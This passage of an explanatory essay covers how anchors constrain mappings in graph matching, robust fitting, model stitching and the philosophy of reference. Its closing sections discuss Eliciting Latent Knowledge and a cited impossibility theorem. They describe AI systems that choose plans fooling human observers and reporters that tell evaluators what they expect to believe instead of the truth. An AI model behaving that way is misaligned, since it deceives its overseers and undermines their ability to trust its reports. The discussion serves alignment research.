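The first term in each row ensures that every correct pair has enough correct seeds nearby. The term √(*n* log *n*) allows for wrong pairs that get a lot of support from wrong seeds by chance. The last term arises because a vertex can lose different numbers of edges in the two copies. A wrong partner with more neighbours may then share more seeds with that vertex than the correct partner.

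Ignoring constants, a network of a million vertices with an average parent degree of 32 needs about 14,000 correct seeds with two hops and 440,000 with one. But the constants are so large that, even if the two copies are identical, the two-hop guarantee can apply only to networks of more than 100 million vertices.

In practice, the algorithm works on much smaller networks. In simulations with 10,000 vertices and average parent degrees of about 4 and 10, the two-hop version clearly beat the one-hop version. It also matched or beat NoisySeeds, an earlier percolation method, even when NoisySeeds used its best acceptance threshold. The two-hop version was the most accurate on a Facebook network from Stanford University, where its accuracy levelled off at around 80 percent. About 15 percent of the shared vertices in that network had no edges in common between the two copies, so no algorithm could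 identify them from the graph.

The proofs assume that the errors are independent of the graphs, which is unlikely if the seeds come from another matching algorithm. If an adversary can choose the errors, the known guarantees require the share of wrong seeds to shrink to zero as the graphs grow. Yu and colleagues tested a case between these extremes by matching 3D models of the same object in different poses, with seeds from an algorithm that uses no anchors. After 100 rounds, the two-hop algorithm had matched more than 80 percent of the vertices correctly, compared with around 60 percent for one hop and 30 percent for NoisySeeds.

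### Errors that cause more errors

In percolation and self-training, a wrong match can help other wrong matches qualify. If each wrong match leads to *m* more on average, one early error results in an average of 1/(1 − *m*) wrong matches, including itself, or 2 when *m* is 0.5 and 10 when *m* is 0.9. If *m* reaches 1, errors can spread through the whole network.

A stricter acceptance threshold reduces *m* but leaves more elements unmatched. In the earlier percolation example, requiring four marks instead of two almost eliminated early errors but raised the number of seeds needed from 5 to 134. In one NoisySeeds simulation, about 10 percent of correct pairs shared only one neighbour, so they could not reach even a threshold of two. *Significance of Side Information in the Graph Matching Problem* (2017) proposes a compromise that sets a lower threshold for pairs that another algorithm has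 already matched. If most of those matches are right, percolation makes fewer early errors and needs fewer seeds.

Another safeguard is to let later rounds revise earlier matches, as *SeedGNN* (2022) does. But a wrong pair pulls the fit towards itself, so it can look more plausible in the next round. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) calls this confirmation bias. A high confidence threshold doesn't fully prevent it, because models can be overconfident. *CoVar* (2026) reports that image predictions with confidence above 0.95 were right less often than their confidence implied.

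The pairs that pass a strict threshold may be the least informative for training. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) used a threshold of 0.95 to select a classifier's own predictions as new training labels. Between 94.6 and 97.7 percent of these labels were correct, but they didn't consistently improve the classifier because they added little new information.

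*PSQE* (Hong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities and the relations between them. Seeds that were 90.5 percent correct led to worse alignment than seeds that were 75.1 percent correct, because the more accurate seeds covered the graph less evenly. The paper's method chooses seeds from every cluster, removes those that conflict, and then adds seeds in sparse regions. This raised the share of entities matched correctly by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points for one alignment model.

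### Compare the anchors with one another

A leave-one-out test fits the mapping without one anchor and measures how far the fitted mapping misses that anchor. It works well when one anchor is wrong and many others are right, but it can fail when wrong anchors are consistent with one another. In the swapped-label example with four anchors, each has a leave-one-out error of 1.70. With the fifth anchor added, the two wrong anchors have errors of 1.62, but the correct anchor at (0, −1) has an error of 1.85 because the best fit without it is a reflection. A fit to all five anchors does identify the wrong ones, since it misses each of them by 1.41 and fits the others exactly.

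You can also look for wrong anchors before fitting anything by checking whether each pair of anchors has the same dot product in both spaces. In the five-anchor example, the three correct anchors pass this test with one another, as do the two swapped ones, but no correct anchor passes it with a swapped one. *Inlier Recovery for Robust Registration via Gram-Matrix Overlap* (2026) treats the search for correct anchors as a variant of the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of vertices that are all joined to one another. Its results suggest that the search can succeed even when the correct anchors are a shrinking share of the total.

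In knowledge graphs, labels can be checked against neighbouring labels. In *Entity Alignment with Noisy Annotations from Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 label the anchors, then removed any label if the neighbours of its entities gave more support to a different match. In a test with synthetic errors, this raised the share of correct labels from about 50 percent to over 90 percent. Without this step, the share of entities matched correctly fell from 74 to 52 percent on an English–French dataset and from 88 to 39 percent on another.

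A conflict between labels doesn't show which one is wrong, and an isolated label can't be checked at all. Chen and colleagues found that collecting labels in many small batches made the checks less effective because the labels in each batch had too few labelled neighbours. Spreading anchors out for coverage therefore makes them harder to check.

Cycle consistency compares different routes between systems, such as translating from A to C directly and through B. If the three maps have unrelated errors, the two results will usually differ. But if people swap the same two labels in B when anchoring it to A and to C, the second map undoes the first map's error, so this error won't make the results differ. The test is also uninformative for methods that translate everything through one shared space, like that of Achara and colleagues, because all routes then agree by construction.

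### Limit the influence of doubtful anchors

Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, describes three alternatives to least squares that are less sensitive to large errors:

- Trimmed least squares fits a fixed number of anchors, choosing those with the smallest errors. Someone has to estimate how many anchors are correct.
- Consensus maximisation looks for the mapping that fits the most anchors to within a chosen tolerance.
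- Truncated least squares caps each anchor's squared error, so a very bad anchor counts no more than a moderately bad one.

All three can be hard to compute exactly. RANSAC, a common approximation for consensus, fits the mapping to small random sets of anchors and keeps the result that agrees with the most of all the anchors. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (2026) uses it in place of ordinary Procrustes. If a fit needs three anchors and 80 percent of all anchors are wrong, about 570 random sets give a 99 percent chance of drawing at least one set with no wrong anchors. But a rotation in 768 dimensions normally needs about 768 anchors. Even if 90 percent of the anchors are correct, the chance that a random set of that size contains no wrong ones is less than one in 10³⁵.

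For latent spaces, it is more practical to fit all the anchors with an error measure that is less sensitive to outliers. *Procrustes Problems on Random Matrices* (2025) compares several such measures on points in the plane. With outliers present, ordinary Procrustes got the rotation angle wrong by about 0.01, while a robust version recovered it almost exactly.

Soft constraints reduce the weight of suspicious anchors instead of removing them all. *Learning with Dual-level Noisy Correspondence for Multi-modal Entity Alignment* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RULE, a method that scores each anchor on whether the entity clearly resembles any candidate and on how closely it resembles its labelled partner. RULE ignores anchors that fail the first test. If an anchor fails only the second, RULE trains the model towards a mixture of the label and the model's own prediction.

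They compared RULE with seven other methods, two of which appear below. The scores are the average share of entities matched correctly on five datasets, without using the entities' names:

| Errors added | EVA | MEAformer | RULE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 67.0% | 73.8% |
| 20% | 34.9% | 64.0% | 70.6% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 54.0% | 64.3% |

Li and colleagues also corrupted the entities' images and descriptions, so wrong anchors account for only part of the decline. When the methods could also use names, MEAformer and RULE scored 95 and 98 percent at the highest error level, but EVA scored only 11 percent. On one dataset with 50 percent errors, replacing RULE's treatment of doubtful anchors with an ordinary squared loss reduced its score from 58 to 32 percent. However, the added errors were random, and mixing a model's predictions into the targets could reinforce a systematic error it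 has already learned.

Asking for each label more than once also reduces random errors. If three people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all share the same misconception, the extra answers won't correct it.

*RANA* (Nan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) simulated a labeller who was right 80 percent of the time about whether a Facebook account and a Twitter account belonged to the same person. As the number of questions rose from 50 to 300, alignment accuracy first fell and then rose. When the labeller's answer conflicts with the alignment model's prediction, RANA queries the labeller about the most similar other pair and uses that answer to decide between them. Starting with 10 percent of the correct pairs, it matched 32 percent of users correctly, compared with 27 percent for the best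 alternative. On two film databases the improvement was only 0.2 percentage points. A real labeller might make the same mistake on both pairs, and the second answer would then confirm the first error.

### Errors that agree

Suppose a share α of the anchors supports the identity and the rest support the reflection across *y* = *x*, with points spread evenly in every direction. The Procrustes matrix is then proportional to α*I* + (1 − α)*P*, where *P* swaps the two coordinates. Its eigenvalues are proportional to 1 and 2α − 1, so the best fit is exactly the identity if α is above one half and the reflection if it is below. Collecting more anchors in the same proportions doesn't change this. If the errors are random instead, the fit can recover the correct mapping even when most anchors are wrong.

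Robust fitting also handles random errors better than consistent ones. In *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020), most of the methods tested could align a 3D shape with a photograph when 80 percent of the correspondences were random errors. But Carlone points out that trimmed, consensus and truncated fitting can all fail when most of the correspondences agree on the same wrong answer. For example, suppose a robot estimates its motion by tracking points in its camera image. If a large moving object fills most of the view, the largest consistent set of points gives the robot's motion relative to that object instead of the room.

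Carlone proposes returning a short list of mappings, at least one of which should be close to the truth. In the robot example, the list could include the motion relative to the room and the motion relative to the object. Choosing between them requires information from another source.

That information may need special treatment in the fit. Suppose one of two medical centres stores its brain scans mirrored, and a technician marks anchors by their position on the screen. The anchors would consistently pair left regions with right ones. Because brains are nearly symmetric, the fit would still be good and leave-one-out errors would be small. A second technician using the same method would choose the same pairs. A marker taped to each patient's left side before the scan would reveal the mistake, but a robust fit would discard the marker as an outlier if it were entered as an ordinary anchor. The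 marker has to be used as a fixed constraint or as a separate test of the finished mapping.

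## Test for mappings that fit every anchor and differ elsewhere

In the five-cell corridor, the anchor (3, C) was correct but useless, because both tied mappings agreed with it. A large system can have thousands of anchors like this, and a mapping may fit them all and still be wrong where no anchor constrains it.

If symmetry is the only reason different mappings fit equally well, the remaining ambiguity comes from the symmetries that leave every anchored element in place. The anchored region is the set of elements that none of these symmetries move. For each element outside it, at least two mappings fit everything known but send that element to different counterparts. If those counterparts differ in value, the element's value is undetermined too.

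### A graph, a plane and two recordings

Suppose two identical graphs each have a connected part of 1,000 vertices with no symmetry, plus two separate corridors of five vertices each. The corridors can swap places, and each can run in either direction, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings fit. No number of anchors in the large part can reduce this, because no edges connect that part to the corridors. All eight mappings match at least 1,000 of the 1,010 vertices correctly, so even the worst is 99 percent accurate. An anchor at the end of one corridor leaves two mappings, because the other corridor can still be reversed.

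For a linear example, suppose the intended mapping in three dimensions is the identity and every anchor lies in the plane *z* = 0. If the anchors span the plane, any linear map that fits them has the form

(*x*, *y*, *z*) → (*x* + *az*, *y* + *bz*, *cz*),

with *a*, *b* and *c* free. If the map must also preserve distances, then *a* and *b* are zero and *c* is 1 or −1. The reflection that sends *z* to −*z* therefore fits as well as the identity, however many anchors the plane contains.

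Flexible functions have even more freedom. Suppose someone wants to match two recordings of the same piece of music, with time measured in bars, and anchors the start of every bar. The mapping *y* = *x* fits all the anchors, but so does

*y* = *x* + 0.05 sin(2π*x*),

which is also smooth and keeps every note in order. The second mapping is right if one musician kept strict time and the other lingered at the start and end of each bar. The two mappings also agree halfway through each bar, so an anchor there wouldn't help. A quarter of the way through, they give 0.25 and 0.30, and an anchor there would separate them.

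### Newman's objection

We have the most freedom when we can choose the relations as well as the elements. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the qualities of our perceptions but only the structure of the external events behind them. Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would be nearly empty. Demopoulos and Friedman reconstruct Newman's argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

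Suppose we know only that some relation among seven pebbles has the structure of a certain seven-member family tree. We can pair the pebbles with the family members in any order and call one pebble the "parent" of another whenever their counterparts are parent and child, which gives the pebbles the required structure. This works for any seven objects, so from the original claim we learn only how many pebbles there are.

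Newman answered the objection that this relation is just an arbitrary list of pairs by arguing that a more natural relation can always have the same pattern. If the first of four objects is related to each of the other three, we can name the first one *a* and the others α, β and γ. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is then a genuine relation that holds between exactly the right objects. It may still seem unimportant, but we can't call one candidate relation more important than another if all we know about them is their structure, which they share.

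Russell accepted the criticism in a letter to Newman, writing that the claim to know only structure was "either false or trivial". He added that he had always assumed some perceptible relations, such as meeting at a point in space and time, could also hold between perceived and unperceived events. That assumption works like an anchor, because it identifies a relation on one side with a relation on the other.

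The objection doesn't apply to graph matching for a similar reason. The person who sets up the problem decides in advance that emails in one network correspond to phone calls in the other, so the method only has to match the people. If the method could also choose which pairs count as edges in the second graph, every pairing of the people could be made to fit perfectly. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that knowing a structure up to isomorphism is far from trivial. It means knowing how the objects are related without knowing which object is which.

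### What fixed observations leave open

A natural response is to use the observable terms as anchors, keeping their usual meanings, and leave only the theoretical terms open. Frank Ramsey's method of restating a theory does this by replacing each theoretical term with a variable. For example, "electrons repel one another" becomes "there is some kind of thing whose members stand in some relation", along with whatever else the theory requires of that kind and relation.

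They constrain the unobserved part surprisingly little. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, proves that the restated theory is true exactly when the original theory has a model that matches the observable world and contains the right number of unobservable objects. If there is such a model, we can pair its unobservable objects with the real ones in any order and carry the model's relations across. This is Newman's construction again, applied only to the unobserved part. (Demopoulos and Friedman had suggested that it was enough for a consistent theory to have only true observable consequences, given the right number of objects. Ketland shows that the condition must be slightly stronger, because such a theory might have no model whose observable part matches the world.)

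Ketland's result also leaves open the relations that connect observable things with unobservable ones. Suppose there are three particles and a detector has clicked. According to our theory, exactly one particle is heavy and only a heavy particle can trigger the detector. If "heavy" and "triggers" are both open, we can apply both to any one of the three particles and the theory comes out true. If we know independently that particle 2 triggered the detector, "heavy" must apply to particle 2. An observation therefore anchors an unobserved object only if something fixes the link between them.

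Another proposal is to count only certain relations, such as natural ones. In *Ramsey equivalence*, Dewar (2017) argues that even with this restriction, Ramsey's restatement is an implausible account of a theory's structural content.

### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

In the 1970s and 1980s, Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language. Suppose we swap every cat with a different cherry and leave everything else in place. We then reinterpret each name to refer to whatever swapped places with its old referent, and reinterpret each predicate in the same way. "Cat" now applies to those cherries, and "asleep" applies to a cherry if it swapped places with a sleeping cat. Every sentence that was true before is still true, so we can't determine from the true sentences alone whether "cat" means cats.

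Putnam concluded that a theory that is ideal by every test we could apply cannot be false, because some interpretation makes it true and nothing marks that interpretation as unintended. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this conclusion incredible and looks for the mistake. Lewis agrees that a description can give meaning to a new term if the other words already have meanings. For example, a detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as the name of whoever committed certain murders. But if every word gets its meaning this way at once, nearly any consistent theory is true in any world with enough things in it.

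Putnam argued that adding a constraint, for example that "cat" refers to whatever causes us to use the word, leaves as many unintended interpretations as before. He called the constraint just more theory, because the words "refers" and "causes" can be reinterpreted too. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to obey the constraint itself, not just make the sentence stating it true. *The model theoretic argument*, PhilPapers' guide to the debate, notes that much of the later literature is about whether Putnam's response to such constraints is acceptable.

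The distinction applies to anchors too. Adding the sentence "cell 5 corresponds to cell E" to a description does not help if the method can reinterpret "cell 5". The anchor breaks the tie because the method has to keep the pair fixed.

Lewis prefers a constraint based on the things we might refer to. Most collections of objects are arbitrary, but some reflect real similarities and differences in nature, which makes them more eligible to be meant. Silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, and green things are less eligible than either. Basic physical properties such as mass and charge are the most eligible, and other properties are less eligible the longer their definitions in those terms. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between using eligible meanings and making our theory true. Reinterpreting "cat" as a mixture of objects chosen by an arbitrary swap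 would score very badly on eligibility.

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and inscrutability*, argues that this reply follows from Lewis's general account of simplicity, but that eligibility may pick out a single, unintended interpretation if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough.

### The simplest mapping may be wrong

Learning methods use a similar preference when several mappings fit the data. They may penalise large weights, favour smooth functions, or allow only a small network. Like eligibility, this preference is a rule that the method follows. It selects among the mappings that fit, but whether it selects the intended one depends on whether that mapping is simple.

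For the two recordings, a preference for smoothness selects *y* = *x*, which is wrong if one musician lingered. For the anchors in a plane, the linear map with the smallest weights sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, *y*, 0). It fits every anchor but discards height, so it is neither the identity nor the reflection. If the map must preserve distances, a penalty on weights doesn't distinguish the identity from the reflection, because their weights are equally large.

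Preferring simplicity may even lead to the wrong answer. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which are often shortcuts that work only on data like the training set. For instance, if every training image of a 3 has a green background, a network may learn to recognise green instead of the digit.

### Equal fit, different predictions

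D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how common this problem was in the models of the time. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early data reveal this difference but not β and *D* separately. These two pairs of values, for example, fit the early data equally well:

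| β (per day) | *D* (days) | Early growth rate, β − 1/*D* | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, models fitted to the same early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the initial guess for *D*.

They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Good performance on ordinary images did not reliably predict good performance on the distorted ones. Using genetic data, they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, all about equally accurate for British people. The correlation between the models' accuracy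 for this group and for people of other backgrounds was only 0.135.

### Stitching models that use different information

A successful stitch between two networks can also be misleading. In the version Smith and colleagues studied, researchers freeze the early layers of one network (the sender) and the late layers of another (the receiver). They train a small linear layer between the two frozen parts so that the combined network gives the right labels. Many researchers took high accuracy as evidence that the two networks represented similar information.

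Smith and colleagues tested this with coloured digits. One network learned to classify images by the shape of the digit, and another by background colour. They trained the stitch between the networks on images where each digit had its own background colour, so shape and colour both predicted the label. Stitching the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the shape network worked at every point they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

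Shape information might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed it by training a sender on plain patches of colour. They then stitched this sender to a network trained only on grey digits. The combination classified the colour patches with 100 percent accuracy.

They then replaced the sender with random noise. They chose a random vector for each class, added noise to make many examples, and trained a stitch from these to the late layers of an ImageNet classifier, which normally identifies objects in photographs with 76 percent accuracy. The table lists the points where they joined the two, from the earliest to the latest:

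| Point in the receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clustered noise | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitches worked because the sender's points were well clustered. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters. Clustering could help because a linear map can send *k* linearly independent vectors to any *k* targets, so if the cluster centres are independent, it can match them to the receiver's classes in any order.

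They demonstrated this freedom most directly by stitching a digit classifier to itself and training the stitch on shifted labels, so that 0 became 1, 1 became 2, and so on. The intended mapping between a network and itself is the identity, yet a stitch that moved every digit to the wrong class also performed well on the shifted labels, especially in later layers. High accuracy therefore showed that the stitch could connect the clusters, but not that it had connected the right ones.

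Some of the success may come from what the stitch itself learns. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights. If that works nearly as well, a successful stitch is poor evidence that the trained networks are similar. But a low score for the random network doesn't show that the trained networks use the same information, since a colour network would also do better than a random one.

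### Hold out whole regions

The usual test of a fitted mapping is to set aside some anchors at random and check whether the mapping predicts them. If it gets 300 random anchors right, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 1 percent. But this bound doesn't apply to cases unlike the anchors. If every anchor lies in the plane *z* = 0, so does every anchor set aside, and both the identity and the reflection across that plane pass the test.

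A better test holds out all the anchors from one region, such as a cluster, a time period or a type of equipment, and fits the mapping to the rest. D'Amour and colleagues did the equivalent with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. For two of the models, they also compared how well predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates. The results were nearly identical for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for the new one.

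A failure shows that the other anchors don't determine the mapping in the held-out region, or that the fitting method extrapolates badly. The final mapping may still be correct in that region, because it can use the anchors that the test removed. Success in one region doesn't guarantee success in another, and the test can't examine a region that has no anchors. In the graph with two corridors, the test can't check the corridors until someone labels at least one corridor cell.

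### Compare mappings that all fit

If two mappings fit every anchor but send a new element to different counterparts, at least one of them is wrong. Detecting this disagreement doesn't require extra labels.

The open elements can sometimes be found exactly. For a graph, this means giving each anchor its own colour and computing the orbits as before; any orbit with more than one vertex is outside the anchored region. For a linear map with no other constraints, a point is in the anchored region exactly when it is a linear combination of the anchors. Anchors that span the plane *z* = 0 determine where (2, 3, 0) goes but not where (2, 3, 1) goes.

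For neural networks, the simplest approach is to train several times with different random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, trained this way, disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary test images and 51 percent of images from ObjectNet, a dataset that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of the increase came from the choice of objects, since the classifiers disagreed on 25 percent of ordinary images of the same classes. They were also right only 26 percent of the time on ObjectNet, and models that make many mistakes can disagree more often. But some classifiers did consistently better on ObjectNet than others, by more than chance would explain.

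Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. If training is equally likely to produce either of two tied mappings, ten independent runs will all produce the same one only 0.2 percent of the time. If training produces one of them 95 percent of the time, all ten runs will agree about 60 percent of the time, whether or not that mapping is right. D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining as a conservative test that doesn't explore every solution. A deliberate search for disagreement, like that of Benaim and colleagues, is a more demanding test.

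### Intervene on one system and check the other

Some mappings look right only because two features always occur together. In Smith and colleagues' coloured digits, every 3 has the same background colour, so no number of ordinary examples can show whether part of a network responds to the shape or the colour. If a 3 is put on the background colour used for 7s, a network that uses shape should still answer 3, and one that uses colour should answer 7. The same difficulty arises for a model trained to report what another model knows, if the truth and what a person would believe agree in all its training examples.

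Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, turn this idea into a general test. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents the original. They then fit the stitch using the second network's responses to these synthetic images and test it on ordinary images. A second network that relies on the same information should respond to a synthetic image much as it does to the original. But if it relies on something the first network ignores, its response will probably be very different, and the stitch will have nothing useful to learn.

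They tried this on two networks, one trained on ordinary photographs and one that identified objects mainly by a single coloured pixel that the researchers had added to each image. With the usual methods, the two networks appeared very similar in their later layers, even when the researchers fitted the stitch by matching the networks' representations of the same images, in effect using those images as anchors. Every image contained both the object and its pixel, so the anchors couldn't separate the object from the pixel. When the researchers used the synthetic images instead, agreement in the later layers fell to chance.

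As a control, they trained a stitch to predict the original images' labels from the synthetic images. Agreement stayed high, so the synthetic images still contained the information that the first network used. The new test also greatly reduced another problem, in which the stitch learned to use coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training.

The test can give false alarms, because two networks may work alike on real photographs but respond differently to synthetic ones. Networks trained on the same photographs with different random seeds also lost some agreement, though less than the pair that used different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and note that no independent measure of true similarity exists to check their results against.

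Interventions also can't break a tie when the symmetry applies to the interventions themselves. For example, in the two corridors with unlabelled actions and identical ends, the identity and the reflection both correctly predict the result of every move.

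## Use human answers as anchors for what a model knows

Anchors can also link a model's internal state to human language. Suppose a trained model predicts what a security camera will show, and people want to know what is really happening in the room. They can pair some of the model's internal states with correct answers, such as "yes, the diamond is there", and use these pairs as anchors to train a second model that answers new questions. However, people most need the answers in situations where they can't supply the anchors.

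Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI systems safe.

### Two reporters that fit every label

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the first part of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system then searches for actions whose predicted recording looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

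To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must represent the hack somehow, so in this sense it "knows" about events that never appear in the recording. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, a model that answers people's questions from the predictor's internal state. The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple situations, where people are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

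At least two reporters would fit these labels perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted recording. It answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

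| What happens | What the recording shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | A photograph with visible edges | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the recording perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes |

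The training labels come from situations like the first three, where both reporters give the same answers. Like anchors on the corridor's middle cell, these labels are correct, but no number of them can distinguish the two reporters. The reporters' answers differ only in the last situation, and someone who relied on the recording would label it "yes", which would rule out the translator. If the system chose its plans using the simulator's answers, it would rate plans that fool people as highly as plans that protect the diamond.

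### Remedies and counterexamples

For each proposed training method, Christiano and colleagues look for a possible case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The case doesn't have to be likely, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though the method might still work in practice.

One remedy is to place anchors where the two reporters disagree. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that people could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label, "no", rules out a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would still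 miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might still have learned something that neither the people nor their assistants had.

Another remedy is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's variables and human concepts. But unlike the model of human reasoning, the dictionary may grow with the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes a billion bits to describe and the translator takes 100 bits for each of the predictor's variables. The penalty then favours the translator only if the predictor has fewer than ten million variables.

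A penalty on computation time faces a similar objection, but Christiano and colleagues found it more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the translator can look up the result, whereas the simulator has to infer it again from the recording. If the training questions required enough difficult reasoning, translation might be the fastest way to answer them. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this, and the questions that people can label may be too easy.

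Training could also penalize the reporter for using later stages of the predictor's computation, since the simulator seems to need the predicted recording, which comes last. But a robber might disable the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. At that point, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter that answers as early as possible might therefore say the diamond is safe, even if the robber later steals it.

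In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Some proposals reward a reporter for giving different answers in situations that look the same on camera. A bad reporter could earn this reward by choosing at random among the events that would explain the recording, using the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness.

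A prize-winning proposal penalises sudden changes in the answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, a screen showing a false picture goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The simulator's answer suddenly switches from "no" to "yes", while the translator's stays at "no". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the translator's answers would also change suddenly.

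Self-training, which uses the reporter's confident answers as new anchors, wouldn't help either. A human simulator would label a perfectly faked recording "yes", and training on that label would reinforce the mistake.

### Any interpretation that makes the answers true

In mathematical logic terms, the labelled answers are a set of sentences, and an interpretation assigns each word to something in the predictor's network. Training searches for an interpretation that makes the sentences true, but there may be many, as in Putnam's argument about cats and cherries. The intended one assigns "diamond" to the network's representation of diamonds. But if a scale under the pedestal registers a weight in exactly the labelled cases where the diamond is there, assigning "diamond" to the representation of that weight also makes the sentences true. That interpretation gives the wrong answer when a thief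 replaces the diamond with a bag of sand.

A wrong interpretation can also pass tests on new sentences, because an interpretation that makes the labelled sentences true also makes all their logical consequences true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and relations, has an interpretation that makes them all true. A sufficiently flexible reporter, with enough parts of the network to work with, could therefore construct an interpretation that fits whatever people would say. It could translate every sentence faithfully under that interpretation and still give the wrong answer about the diamond.

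One possible remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who study what the parts of a neural network compute. The reporter receives part of the predictor and outputs a description of what that part represents. Its score depends on whether an expert who has examined the part agrees. Training would start with small parts and work up to the network's conclusions about the diamond. The experts could also follow the predictor through its training. For example, if they know when it starts to learn about cats, they can look for the part that represents cats as it forms.

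Unlike answers about recordings, these labels pair a part of the network with its meaning, so an interpretation that ignores how the network works would no longer fit. But experts can explain only some of what a large network does, and the reporter would learn any mistakes they consistently make.

The original tie can also recur between a reporter that says what a part of the network represents and one that says what an expert would conclude about it, because the two agree wherever the experts are right. The remedy therefore helps only if experts who can see inside the network are harder to mislead than people who watch the recording. Even then, the reporter would state the predictor's beliefs about the diamond, which could be wrong.

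### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the tie between the translator and the simulator into a theorem. One of their examples is an AI agent that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer, the evaluator, checks the agent's answers, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. The theorem uses these definitions:

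- An answer is truthful if it is true.
- An answer is honest if it is the one that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes. A referee who trusts a linesman with 99 percent accuracy is honest every time but untruthful when the linesman is wrong.
- An agent is robustly capable under a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them.
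- An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to consider right.
- A training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under training conditions but would make some under other conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the training strategy is indifferent between the agents that are robustly capable in training.

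The proof compares two goals. One gives a point for the answer that is most likely to be true, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. The evaluator is always right during training, so the same answers score best on both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions therefore earns the highest reward in training, and an indifferent training strategy may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model implies a different one.

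The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. If training could produce any agent that fits the feedback, and a dishonest agent fits, then training could produce a dishonest one. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, which could be very rare or almost certain.

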